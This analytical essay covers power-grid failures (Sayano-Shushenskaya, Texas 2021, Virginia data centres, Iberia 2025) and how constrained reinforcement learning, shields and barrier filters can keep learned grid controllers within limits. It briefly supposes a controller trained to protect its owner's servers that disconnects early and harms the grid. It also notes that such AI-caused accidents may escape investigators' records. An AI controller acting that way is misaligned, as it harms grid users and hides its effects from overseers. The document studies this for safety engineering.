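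### A turbine sent back and forth through its vibration range

On 17 August 2009, Unit 2 broke loose at Sayano-Shushenskaya in southern Siberia, Russia's largest hydroelectric station. Gutterman (2009), in *Negligence a Factor in Russian Power Plant Accident That Killed 75*, reported that Rostekhnadzor, Russia's industrial safety agency, had found that part of the 1,500-ton unit snapped its bolts and flew 14 metres into the air, and that the flood that followed wrecked the plant.

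Tests in the late 1980s had shown that these large water turbines ran smoothly and efficiently at high output, and less efficiently but acceptably at low output. At outputs in between, the water struck the turbine hard enough to make it vibrate strongly. Engineers recommended avoiding that range, but a turbine has to pass through it when moving from low to high output.

This mattered little while the station produced steady power. According to Hydrolink (2020), other stations normally adjusted their output to keep the grid's frequency stable, a demanding job in a region with smelters whose electricity use changes suddenly. The night before the accident, a fire at the Bratskaya station, which usually did this work, forced Sayano-Shushenskaya to take over. Water Power Magazine reports that Sayano-Shushenskaya's total output swung between 2,800 and 4,400 MW overnight. An automatic system shared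 these changes among the turbines. Unit 2 took the largest swings because the station had made it the lead unit. Its output moved between 170 and 600 MW, and it entered the vibration zone six times.

Some crossings were probably unavoidable. Suppose six turbines can each run at 0–200 MW or at 500–600 MW, and all six are at 600 MW. They can shed 600 MW by dropping to 500 MW each, but to shed 1,600 MW, the size of that night's swing, at least two have to cross to the lower range. A load-sharing program can still control which turbines cross and how often. It could spare a turbine in poor condition if it had a measure of each turbine's condition and a limit or penalty on crossing. The zone at Sayano-Shushenskaya was only "not recommended", so in effect it was a soft constraint with no penalty.

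A vibration trip, which shuts a machine down when it shakes too much, would have protected Unit 2 whatever the load-sharing system did. The station had fitted new vibration monitoring to the unit in 2009, but the monitoring was out of service. Control-room staff did not consider vibration when deciding how to run the turbines. They had picked Unit 2 as the lead because it had recently come back from maintenance and seemed the most reliable. The Investigative Committee of Russia found that vibration at the turbine bearing reached 840 microns, when the permitted maximum was 160.

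Rostekhnadzor concluded that the vibration, together with lax maintenance and inspection, had caused metal fatigue in the studs that held the unit down. Fatigue cracks grow over many cycles, so one night of regulation can hardly have caused them by itself. More likely, the automatic system caused the final failure of a machine that months of vibration had already weakened. Hydrolink's account of the last moments begins at 08:13:25 with Unit 2 suddenly losing its entire electrical load, which would have been a further shock.

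The Investigative Committee charged members of the station's equipment monitoring service with breaking safety rules. It accused them of letting the unit vibrate for a long time and of failing to fix the fault during repairs from January to March 2009. The charges are fair but incomplete, because a working automatic trip can shut down a unit even if no one notices the fault.

### Power cuts that reduced the fuel supply

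The Texas blackouts of February 2021 involved a feedback loop between the power and gas industries, neither of which had a full picture of it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory reliability standards for the grid, published their joint inquiry as *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days in freezing weather, and at least 210 people died.

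The grid came close to a much larger failure in the early hours of 15 February. Frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and if it stays too low, power stations disconnect automatically to protect their machinery, which makes the shortage worse. Frequency began to slip at about 12:18 a.m. At 1:20 ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, ordered 1,000 MW of cuts to customers and soon afterwards another 1,000 MW, but generators kept failing. Frequency then fell below the level at which relays would disconnect about 17,000 MW of power stations after nine minutes, which could have blacked out the whole system. It stayed below that level for more than four minutes before further cuts brought it back. By 7 p.m. the cuts had reached 20,000 MW.

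The cuts stopped the fast loop but fed a slower one. Gas wells and processing plants need electricity, and many Texan power stations burn gas. If each megawatt of cuts eventually removes $g$ megawatts of generation through lost fuel, operators have to cut again to cover that loss, and then again. An initial shortage of $S$ grows to

$$S\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots) = \frac{S}{1-g}$$

as long as $g$ is below one. With $g = 0.1$, a shortage of 10,000 MW becomes about 11,100 MW, and with $g = 0.5$ it becomes 20,000 MW. Nothing oscillates here, because each round pushes in the same direction as the last.

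$g$ depends heavily on which customers lose power. If a 5 MW gas compressor supplies a 500 MW power station, switching it off removes 5 MW of demand but also 500 MW of generation. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), a presentation of preliminary findings, reported that most of the gas production and processing facilities surveyed had not been identified as critical or protected from power cuts.

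Some sites in the fuel supply chain for power stations had signed up to be cut off through ERCOT's emergency demand-response programme. The programme is meant to reduce the need for rolling blackouts, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. UT Austin's *New Data on February Texas Blackouts Reveals Unprecedented Impact* reported that 67 electric meters in this supply chain were enrolled when ERCOT called on the programme on 15 February. The number of sites may be lower, because one site can have several meters. The programme bought reductions in demand and counted a megawatt cut at a gas plant the same as a megawatt cut at a shopping centre.

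Nobody knows how large $g$ was. According to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*, power losses at gas facilities accounted for 21.5% of the fall in gas production, but this figure includes both rolling blackouts and weather damage to power lines. MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, from an association of Minnesota utilities, explains that the share due to rolling blackouts is unknown because many critical gas sites were missing from the utilities' lists.

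The loop didn't start the crisis. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60% had already failed or lost output by 14 February, before ERCOT ordered any cuts. Across Texas and the neighbouring states that the storm hit, frozen equipment caused 44.2% of generator failures, and gas supply problems caused 27.3%. Of the freezing failures, 81% happened at temperatures that the owners had said their units could withstand.

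Utilities have since found out where the gas sites are. The Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation's *Texas grapples with gas, grid failure behind winter blackout* lists how many critical gas facilities three utilities knew about before and after the storm. Oncor went from 35 to 795, AEP Texas from 11 to 171 and Texas-New Mexico Power from 2 to 177. Together, they had known about 48 of the 1,143 facilities before the storm. Electricity companies complained that the gas companies hadn't told them, and gas companies replied that nobody had asked. The inquiry made 28 recommendations, and in February 2024 FERC approved two new cold-weather standards that resulted from the inquiry, according to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News*.

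### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

On 10 July 2024, data centres in Northern Virginia drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously. The grid equipment and the data centre equipment both worked as their owners had configured them.

At about 7 p.m. a surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt (kV) line and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches disconnected the line within a twentieth of a second and then tried to reconnect it, because many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit, and the area's voltage dipped again to between 25% and 40% of normal. NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, gives the time of each dip. The last column of the table shows when the dips would have occurred if the utility had programmed every attempt from the third dip onwards to come 45 seconds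 later.

| Dip | Duration (milliseconds) | Seconds after the first dip | With a 45-second longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 66 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 58 | 15.9 | 60.9 |
| 4 | 50 | 21.3 | 66.3 |
| 5 | 66 | 76.2 | 121.2 |
| 6 | 59 | 81.7 | 126.7 |

Data centres ride through a voltage dip on batteries and normally return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But the batteries can only carry the load for a short time, and several dips in a row may mean an outage is coming. Many sites therefore count the dips. Typically, after three within one minute, a site switches to its backup supply and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. In this incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 MW of load left the grid, and it did not return for hours. Some of the remaining lost load probably came from sites with flywheel-and-diesel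 backup, which typically also have to be reconnected by hand but switch over without needing a third dip.

With the longer wait in the last column, no three dips would have fallen within 60 seconds of each other. Some sets of three would have exceeded that window by less than a second, however, and a site that counted dips over two minutes would still have disconnected. Much depended on two timing settings that different companies had chosen independently. NERC advises grid companies to take such load losses into account when they set up automatic reclosing.

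The grid handled the 2024 disturbance well. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled after about four minutes. Voltage peaked at 7% above nominal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that was raising it.

A similar but much larger loss occurred on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reported that a single line failure at 7:56 a.m. led data centres drawing 2,970 MW to disconnect. The sudden drop in load raised the grid's voltage, which led data centres drawing another 1,099 MW to disconnect. These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than the overall drop of about 3,800 MW. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes. Unlike most of the loss in 2024, the second wave was a feedback loop in the strict sense, because the first disconnections caused the voltage rise that triggered it.

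### Rules for data centres

NERC has so far required little of the data centres themselves. In May, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) asked grid companies to take seven steps, including collecting each data centre's protection settings and fastest expected change in demand, testing new sites before they open, and installing fault recorders. The companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for skipping the steps. Through an earlier, milder alert, NERC had found that the companies generally lacked adequate procedures for this kind of load.

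FERC and NERC are preparing binding rules. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order issued six days before the July event, gave NERC until the end of the year to file standards. The drafts that NERC (2026) released for comment in August cover modelling data, communication with grid operators, and the coordination of protection settings. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the drafts passed their final ballot in October, and Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November.

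None of these drafts requires a data centre to stay connected through a dip. PJM expects NERC to add that requirement in 2027 and has developed its own rules in the meantime. Egan and Choi (2026) presented them to PJM's planning committee in September. PJM filed the rules with FERC in November, citing the July event, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

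According to Walton, NERC's standards would apply to sites of 50 MW or more. Thirty-one data centres of 49 MW each would therefore be exempt, though together they would use as much power as the load that disconnected from the grid in 2024. The cut-off may be a sensible way to limit paperwork, but the sites' combined load affects the grid, as it does when car chargers follow the same price.

### Rising voltage in Spain and Portugal

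On 28 April 2025, fifteen months before the second Virginia event, the same kind of loop helped black out Spain and Portugal. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, which was all the demand on the mainland grid. According to Digital Substation, the first generators disconnected at 12:32 and the collapse lasted about 90 seconds. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

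A grid relies on reactive power to hold voltage steady. Reactive power is the part of an alternating current that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Long lines that carry little power raise the voltage, and generators can lower it by absorbing reactive power. If a generator that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises. It also tends to rise when power stations reduce their output quickly, because the lines then carry less power.

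Generators also disconnect themselves when the voltage is too high, to protect their equipment. Suppose a region has many solar parks whose protection limits are 1 kV apart, starting at 431 kV, and each park that disconnects raises the voltage by 1.5 kV. When the voltage reaches 431 kV, the first park disconnects and the voltage rises to 432.5 kV. That is above the next park's limit, so it disconnects too, and so on until no parks remain. If each disconnection raised the voltage by only 0.8 kV, the process would stop after one park. The loop gain is 1.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, and every park obeys its own limit in both.

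The expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, had 49 members and was led by experts from two unaffected grid operators. In March, ENTSO-E (2026) announced the panel's conclusion that many factors had interacted, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, rapid output reductions, and generator disconnections in Spain. Automatic disconnection was therefore a central part of the collapse. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reports that the protection in some household rooftop solar units also switched them off.

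The role of prices is less clear. Solar and wind farms often cut their output when the price drops, and automatic trading can make many of them do so together, which would quickly reduce the load on the lines. But *28 April 2025 Blackout*, ENTSO-E's summary of the causes, lists rapid output reductions without attributing them to prices. The blackout is good evidence that fast changes in output are dangerous on a grid with weak voltage control, but there is too little evidence to attribute it to price-following software.

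Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables. Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid and took part in the investigation, denied doing anything wrong. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) recommends ways to make the power system more secure and improve coordination.

A 90-second collapse leaves a control room almost no time to diagnose the problem and act. ERCOT's operators had nine minutes and used nearly half of them. So protection against a voltage cascade also has to be automatic. For instance, generators can absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises, before any of them reaches its limit.

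### How far fixed rules are a guide to learned ones

In these feedback loops, the grid's response does not depend on how the connected equipment makes its decisions. When a data centre cuts its demand by 50 MW, the voltage rises by the same amount whether a simple counter or a neural network gave the command. The accidents are therefore direct evidence of what an AI controller could set off, but they provide little evidence of how often it would.

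A large advantage of fixed rules is that people can work through them. Once NERC had described the counting rule, anyone with the times of the six dips could see why the load had disconnected and look for delays that would have kept it connected. Engineers can't read such a rule off a learned controller, so they have to test it. Testing every combination of five depths and five durations for each of three dips, with five possible gaps between one dip and the next, takes 390,625 runs. A simulator can manage that, but the results cover only the conditions tested and go out of date when the controller is retrained.

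Before July 2024, however, this advantage was mainly theoretical. The grid's operators did not anticipate the loss, and NERC learned about the counting rule afterwards by talking to data-centre owners. An undisclosed fixed rule is about as unpredictable to others on the grid as a neural network. NERC's alert would help with both kinds of control, since it calls for a review whenever a site changes its settings or equipment. It would be sensible to treat retraining as such a change, because it can alter a controller's behaviour without changing any listed setting.

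Learned controllers may also react to trouble sooner, as Phaidra's cooling agent does when a load suddenly increases. At Sayano-Shushenskaya, a controller with a demand forecast and a working vibration sensor could have planned the night's operation so that the turbines crossed the bad zone as rarely as possible and Unit 2 never crossed it. Predictive control could do much of this without learning, but with either method someone would have had to specify that crossings were harmful.

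Better foresight doesn't necessarily help the grid. A data centre's owner loses money if the servers go down but, under most present rules, loses nothing if the voltage rises for everyone else. A controller trained to minimise the owner's losses might learn that two dips in quick succession usually mean a third, and disconnect after the second. In July 2024 such a controller would have disconnected half a second after the first dip, about 15 seconds before the counting rule did, which would have protected the servers better but given the grid less time. A firm requirement to stay connected through brief dips would rule this out.

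In Texas, foresight would have been of limited use. A program that chose which customers to cut off to minimize harm would have worked from the same lists as the utilities, which included 48 gas sites instead of 1,143. In principle, it might have learned from experience that gas supplies fall when certain districts lose power, but Texas had last needed such cuts ten years earlier, so the program would have had far too few examples.

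These four cases also can't show whether automation makes grids more or less dangerous overall, because investigators report on failures but not on routine successes, such as a line switching itself back on after a lightning strike.

An accident caused by an AI controller might not be recorded as one. NERC classed the 2024 loss as customer-initiated because the sites' own equipment had disconnected them, and a voltage trace would look the same if a learned controller had given the command. Outsiders may not know what software was running, as with the Dutch batteries. The fault recorders that NERC wants at data centres capture electrical behaviour. To establish whether an optimiser caused an accident, investigators would also need a log of the software's version, inputs and commands, and the owner would have to be willing to share it.

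## Limits built into learning and into the choice of action

The load-sharing calculation at Sayano-Shushenskaya did not penalize sending a turbine through its vibration range. For a learned controller, the simplest remedy is to add such a penalty to the reward, but the right size for the penalty is hard to set.

Suppose the air in a server room must stay at or below 27°C, and each extra degree saves €100 a day. If the penalty is €90 a day for each degree above the limit, a controller that runs the room at 30°C still saves €30 a day, so it will run the room as hot as the equipment allows. A penalty of €110 keeps the room at 27°C. But if the electricity price doubles during a heatwave, each degree saves €200, and the controller will exceed the limit despite the €110 penalty. A penalty on the square of the excess avoids this sudden switch but always leaves some excess. If the penalty is $P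 x^2$ for an excess of $x$ degrees, and each degree saves €100, the cheapest excess is $100/(2P)$, which is 1°C at $P = 50$ and 0.1°C at $P = 500$.

A huge penalty for breaching a safety limit can far outweigh the savings the controller is supposed to find. If good settings differ by €5 a day and a breach costs €1 million, one accidental breach in training counts as much as 200,000 days of those savings. Forbidding every breach in training also causes problems. According to *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a power grid controller trained this way learns only whether an action was allowed, not how to improve, and often settles early on an overly cautious policy. The paper therefore uses a graded cost based on the share of the grid outside its voltage and line limits.

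### A price that adjusts itself during training

Instead of choosing a penalty, the designer can choose how much violation to tolerate and let training find the price. A constrained Markov decision process is a problem with states, actions and rewards in which each step also has a separate cost, such as the number of degrees above a limit. The task is

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \varepsilon$$

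where $\pi$ is the policy, $J_R$ its expected reward, $J_C$ its expected cost and $\varepsilon$ the tolerated amount. The usual method combines the two into

$$L = J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - \varepsilon)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a price on violation. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - \varepsilon)\bigr)$$

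The penalty weight rises when the policy's violation of the limit is greater than $\varepsilon$ and falls when it is less. The constant $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes.

In the server room, suppose the tolerated average excess is 0.1°C, $\eta$ is 50, and the equipment can run at most 1°C over the limit. If the price starts at €62, breaking the limit saves more than it costs, so the controller runs 1°C too hot and the price rises by €45 to €107. The controller then returns to 27°C, and the price falls by €5 a round until it is below €100 and the controller runs hot again. Training has found roughly the right price without being given the saving per degree, which is the method's main attraction.

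The controller ends up running 1°C too hot in one training round out of ten. Its average excess over all rounds meets the limit of 0.1°C, but the version that engineers install is either 1°C too hot or not too hot at all, depending on when they stopped training. The penalty for overheating settles more easily if each further degree saves less than the one before.

### Averages and worst cases

A limit on average excess does little to restrict any single breach. If the limit is 27°C, an average excess of 0.1°C can mean a room that is always at 27.1°C, or one that is at 37°C for 1% of the time, about 14 minutes a day. The designer also has to count temperatures below the limit as zero excess. If they count as negative, an hour at 22°C cancels an hour at 32°C.

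Su and colleagues distinguish cumulative limits of this kind from instantaneous ones, which must hold at every step, and note that most limits on a power grid are instantaneous. Cumulative limits make sense where a short excess is harmless, as it can be for some power lines. Designers can also require the total violation to stay below a threshold with a probability of, say, 99%. This limits how often the total exceeds the threshold, but not by how much.

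Conditional value at risk (CVaR) addresses severity. At the 99% level, it is the average of the worst 1% of outcomes. For an excess $X$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.99}(X) = \min_c \left\{ c + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(0, X - c)]}{0.01} \right\}$$

where the best $c$ marks the point at which the worst 1% begins. A room that is 10°C too warm for 1% of the time has a CVaR of 10°C, and one that is always 0.1°C too warm has a CVaR of 0.1°C. A limit of 1°C on CVaR therefore rules out the first and allows the second. To guarantee the same protection with a limit on the plain average, the designer would have to set it at 0.01°C, which would forbid both.

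CVaR is still an average, so a limit on it would allow an excess of 10°C for 0.1% of the time. It is also harder to estimate, because only the worst ten of every 1,000 simulated cases count. Those ten cases won't include a failed pump unless the simulator models one.

### Constrained training on simulated grids

The fullest test of constrained training on grids, in *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), gave poor results. The paper presents a set of benchmark tasks built with grid operators from France, Britain and Germany. In each task, a controller must keep a grid running for a month, in five-minute steps, in Grid2Op, a simulator developed by the French operator RTE. The controller acts mainly by switching lines and regrouping connections inside substations. Researchers label the grids by their number of buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

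On the smallest grid, with 14 buses, PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, kept the power on for 74% of the month on average. Marchesini and colleagues also trained two versions of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, one with a constraint on unmet demand and isolated sections of grid, and the other with a constraint on overloaded lines. Both versions failed to control the grid and still frequently exceeded the allowed level of violations. The constrained controllers overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained ones. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made it harder to learn to run the grid at all.

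The rule for updating the penalty weight may have contributed to the failures. The tolerated amount, $\varepsilon$, was zero for unmet demand and isolated sections, since neither should ever happen. The measured violation can't be negative, so with $\varepsilon = 0$ the weight can rise but never fall, and early mistakes keep it high after the controller has improved. This would not explain the failure on overloads, where the tolerated amount was above zero. The test also covered only one constrained algorithm and limited training to 48 hours.

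A simple rule outside the learned policy worked far better. It took no action while every line was below 95% of its capacity and used the learned controller only when a line reached that level. With this rule, PPO survived 99% of the month on the 14-bus grid. On a 36-bus grid with unexpected line failures, however, the rule raised survival only from 6% to 17%.

Zhang and colleagues had more success on larger Grid2Op networks. They started from ACE, an earlier method in which a language model suggests actions during training. They first added a safety critic, a neural network that estimates future violations, and then a language model prompted to take the limits into account when correcting poor switching decisions.

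| Grid and method | Steps with an overloaded line | Steps with a voltage violation | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 buses: ACE | 1.38% | 2.46% | 619 |
| With safety critic | 1.50% | 3.67% | 684 |
| With critic and safety prompts | 0.82% | 1.44% | 1,028 |
| 118 buses: ACE | 0.85% | 6.79% | 190 |
| With safety critic | 0.49% | 3.11% | 271 |
| With critic and safety prompts | 0.42% | 1.73% | 357 |

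On the smaller grid, the safety critic used alone increased both kinds of violation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it over-penalised some actions there and was more useful on the larger grid, where the set of possible actions is huge. Another explanation is possible, because under their published settings the critic's output is always below 1, but the penalty on the controller applies only when the output exceeds 1. If the code matches those settings, the penalty was always zero, and the critic could affect the controller only through the part of the network they share.

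On the larger grid, the best controller ran for 357 steps, or about 30 hours, before the simulated grid collapsed. A low violation rate also means less if the run is short. On the smaller grid, a method guided by physical rules had the fewest overloads, at 0.45% of steps, but kept the grid running for only 514 steps.

### Checking each action before it takes effect

A safety filter leaves the learned policy as it is and corrects individual actions. The optimiser proposes an action, a model predicts its result, and the filter sends the nearest action whose predicted result is acceptable. If $u_{\text{prop}}$ is the proposal, the filter solves

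$$\min_u\; \|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the predicted result being acceptable}$$

Model predictive control searches for the cheapest acceptable action, whereas a filter searches for the one that changes the proposal least.

Some limits can be enforced without prediction. An action mask removes forbidden actions before the controller chooses, for example by removing "stop" for a chiller that started 20 minutes ago. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the mask removes the first, rescaling raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. A spending cap on an ordering agent is the same type of limit.

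For limits on the result, the designer has to decide how quickly the system may approach them. Let $h$ be the distance to the limit, here $27 - T$ for a temperature $T$. The control barrier condition is

$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_{\text{now}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the discount factor with the same symbol. At 25°C the distance is 2°C. With $\gamma = 0.2$, it must still be at least 1.6°C after the next step, so the next temperature may be at most 25.4°C. The following ceilings are 25.72°C and about 25.98°C. The room may keep warming by smaller and smaller steps, but it never reaches 27°C. With $\gamma = 1$ the condition only requires the next temperature to be within the limit. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the continuous-time version, which limits how fast $h$ may fall.

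Suppose the servers add 1°C per step and fans running at $u$ per cent remove $0.02u$ degrees. To save electricity, the optimiser proposes running the fans at 20%, which would bring the room from 25°C to 25.6°C. The barrier condition allows at most 25.4°C, so the filter raises the fan speed to 30%. If the optimiser had proposed 40%, the filter would not have changed it.

A decision to switch a power line is harder to adjust because a line is either open or closed. A shield simulates the proposed switch and, if the result would break a limit, replaces it with a fallback action, often doing nothing. A predictive filter looks further ahead. It accepts a proposal only if it can find later actions that stay within every limit and end in a state known to be safe. Otherwise, it follows the last safe plan it found.

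A limit on the rate of change, like the one proposed for Dutch batteries, is cruder, but it can make a filter more reliable because many models are accurate only for small changes.

### What filters added in grid experiments

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) compared controllers with and without a shield in Grid2Op. The shield simulated each action one step ahead. If the action was predicted to load a line above 98% of its limit, the shield blocked it and the controller did nothing. In the most elaborate version, the shield checked the actions of a two-level controller whose upper level chose from a short list of switching actions. Each run lasted at most 200 steps.

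| Test and controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, line outage: unfiltered policy | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Same policy type with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Large grid: unfiltered policy | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| Shield only | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| Two-level controller, unfiltered | 200 | 98% | 0 |
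| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

After a line outage, the shield tripled survival but did not keep lines within their limits. Doing nothing is a poor fallback when a line is already overloaded. The two-level controller with a shield did much better, but its shield intervened only once in four runs, so most of the improvement probably came from the policy. Malik did not report an outage test of the two-level controller without its shield, which would have shown how much the policy contributed.

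Malik concludes that the learned policy and the shield are both essential, but the large-grid results don't support that. All four controllers survived the full run there, and the learned policy's peak loading was almost as low without the shield as with it. The run was also short, since 200 steps cover less than 17 hours at Grid2Op's usual five-minute steps. The small grid under normal conditions gives a clearer comparison. The learned policy survived 188 steps with a shield and 164 without one, while random actions with a shield survived 102, because a shield can remove bad actions but can't supply a good plan.

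In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, Shamseldein (2026) put two checks between a learned controller and 48 simulated generators on a 140-bus model of the grid in north-eastern North America. One uses a linear formula to estimate the power flow that a proposal would produce on every line. The other simulates grid frequency over the next second and rejects the proposal if frequency would fall too far or change too fast. After a rejection, a conventional PID controller takes over.

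An early version of the learned controller chose each generator's output directly, and the first check rejected every proposal because the outputs jumped by gigawatts. Shamseldein then had the controller choose changes from the current output, discouraged large changes during training, smoothed the proposed changes and capped them at 300 MW per tenth of a second. The rejection rate fell to about 1%. The cap is far looser than a real power station's limits, so the smaller proposals probably reduced rejections more than the cap did.

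The learned controller cut the accumulated control error by more than 99% compared with PID, but PID's error was already close to zero. Shamseldein acknowledges that the figure can mislead, because the simulator itself balanced supply and demand at every step. The fallback results are more informative. The main tests used a grid with 30% less inertia than normal. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. With normal inertia, the PID controller had to replace 99.9% of the learned controller's proposals. The grid stayed within the limits being checked, so an owner who looked only at those limits would not notice that the learned controller was in effect switched off.

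### Language models that propose grid commands

Most published tests of language models in grid operation use the same propose-and-check arrangement, and they take place in simulation. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a model to propose which lines to open, in a restricted format that ordinary grid software can read and check. The model learns from an optimisation program's solutions and is meant to produce candidate plans faster when operators are short of time.

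*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, describes an agent that repairs faults by trial and error. In one example, the agent disconnected a line, ran a power-flow calculation and found the voltage too high at two buses. It then lowered the generators' setpoints. The agent may repeat this cycle up to 50 times. A conventional solver calculates the voltages, so the language model doesn't have to predict them. On a live grid, an agent would have to run such trials on a copy of the network, because even the first failed repair would affect customers.

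Zhang and colleagues avoid live errors by their language model by using it only to train the controller. Every 200 training steps, the model reviewed poor decisions and suggested alternatives. The simulator tried these alternatives, and the results were added to the training data. This lengthened training from about 5 hours to 35.

### When the model or the sensor is wrong

A filter's guarantee applies to its model of the plant and may not hold for the plant itself. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, measured how much protection a filter loses when its model is wrong. The filter simulates each command on a 14-bus grid and releases it only if it would not overload a line, cut off a section or break any other limit. A random generator produced the commands in place of a language model, so the test can't measure how often a real agent would propose something unsafe.

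When the model was exact, the filter accepted no unsafe commands. This was almost inevitable, because the same model was also used to classify commands as unsafe. When the load at each bus was up to 20% above or below its measured value, the filter accepted 5.63% of the unsafe commands. When every line could carry 20% less than the model assumed, the filter accepted 30.09%. Random errors in the loads partly cancel each other, but the errors in line capacity all made the grid look safer than it was.

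The usual remedy is a robust margin, which makes the filter assume the worst error it might face. If Rafy's filter had limited lines to 80% of their modelled ratings, it would have caught every command that got through because of the rating error. But when the ratings were correct, it would have left a fifth of each line's capacity unused. The cooling controller's rejection rule used a smaller margin of this kind, adding one standard deviation to each prediction.

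In the server room, suppose the sensor can be wrong by up to $s$ degrees and the model's prediction for the next step by up to $w$. If the room stays at a true temperature $T$, the next temperature could be as high as $T + w$, so the barrier condition requires

$$T + w \le 27 - (1-\gamma)(27 - T)$$

which simplifies to $T \le 27 - w/\gamma$. Allowing for the sensor as well, the highest reading at which the filter may hold the room steady is

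$$27 - s - \frac{w}{\gamma}$$

With $s = 0.5$, $w = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, that is 25°C. Raising $\gamma$ to 1 shrinks the margin from 2°C to 0.8°C, but the filter no longer slows the room's approach to the limit. These margins work only if the actual errors are no larger than the assumed ones. If the sensor read 3°C too low, the filter with the 2°C margin would hold the room at a reading of 25°C and a true temperature of 28°C, even with an exact model.

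Another way to depend less on a perfect filter is to train the policy to propose acceptable actions. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, learned the filter's model from data and trained the policy towards the actions the filter allowed. They also credited each result to the corrected action that produced it, because crediting the policy's original proposal would teach the policy that dangerous proposals turn out well. Their controller violated no safety limits when balancing a simulated pole on a cart, a far simpler system than a power grid.

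### When no safe action is left

A filter can only choose among actions the equipment can carry out. In the server room, fans at full speed remove 2°C per step. If a sudden computing job adds 2.5°C per step, the room warms by at least 0.5°C per step whatever the filter does. Over five steps it warms by at least 2.5°C, so it must be at or below 24.5°C when the job begins to stay within the 27°C limit. A filter that measures only the distance to 27°C would have allowed the room to be at 26°C at that point.

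The distance used in the barrier condition must therefore measure how far the system is from the last point at which it can still be kept within its safety limit. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, applying a known barrier function is comparatively easy, and the main challenge is finding one that stays valid given the equipment's limits. For a plant with hundreds of interacting valves, this can't be done with a simple subtraction like the one that gave 24.5°C.

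A predictive filter can detect the danger only if it simulates at least five steps ahead and includes the job in the simulation. Malik's shield predicted one step ahead, and Malik names longer predictions as future work, particularly for overloads that build up slowly. Preparing for the worst job by keeping the room at 24.5°C also costs €250 a day in this example, even if such a job arrives only once a year. An owner could instead limit how quickly new computing jobs may start, which would make the smaller margin safe.

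### Several filters on one system

Two filters that show no fault when tested separately can break a shared limit when they run together. Suppose a cable can carry 100 MW and two data centres each draw 45 MW. Each filter allows any increase that keeps the total at or below 100 MW, assuming the other site's draw stays the same. Both sites need more power, so each adds the 10 MW its filter allows, and the total reaches 110 MW. Each filter then cuts 10 MW, the total returns to 90 MW, and the cycle starts again.

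The barrier condition helps if each site may take only a share $\gamma$ of the spare capacity in one step. With $n$ sites, they take at most $n\gamma$ of it together, so the cable stays within its limit as long as

$$\gamma \le \frac{1}{n}$$

At $\gamma = 0.2$, the guarantee holds for up to five sites. Adding a sixth removes it for all of them, even though the first five filters are the same. The cable's owner could prevent this by dividing the spare capacity among the sites at each step, but every site would have to communicate with the owner and obey the allocation. Malik tested a single controller and left multiple controllers to future work.

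### Swings within the limits

A filter that enforces every limit may still let a plant swing forever. Suppose the server room also has a lower limit of 23°C, and a badly tuned controller aims for 25°C with a loop gain of −1.2. Without a filter, a deviation of 1°C grows until something breaks. A filter that only enforces the two limits stops the growth at 2°C, but the room then alternates between 23°C and 27°C at every step, which wears out the fans and valves.

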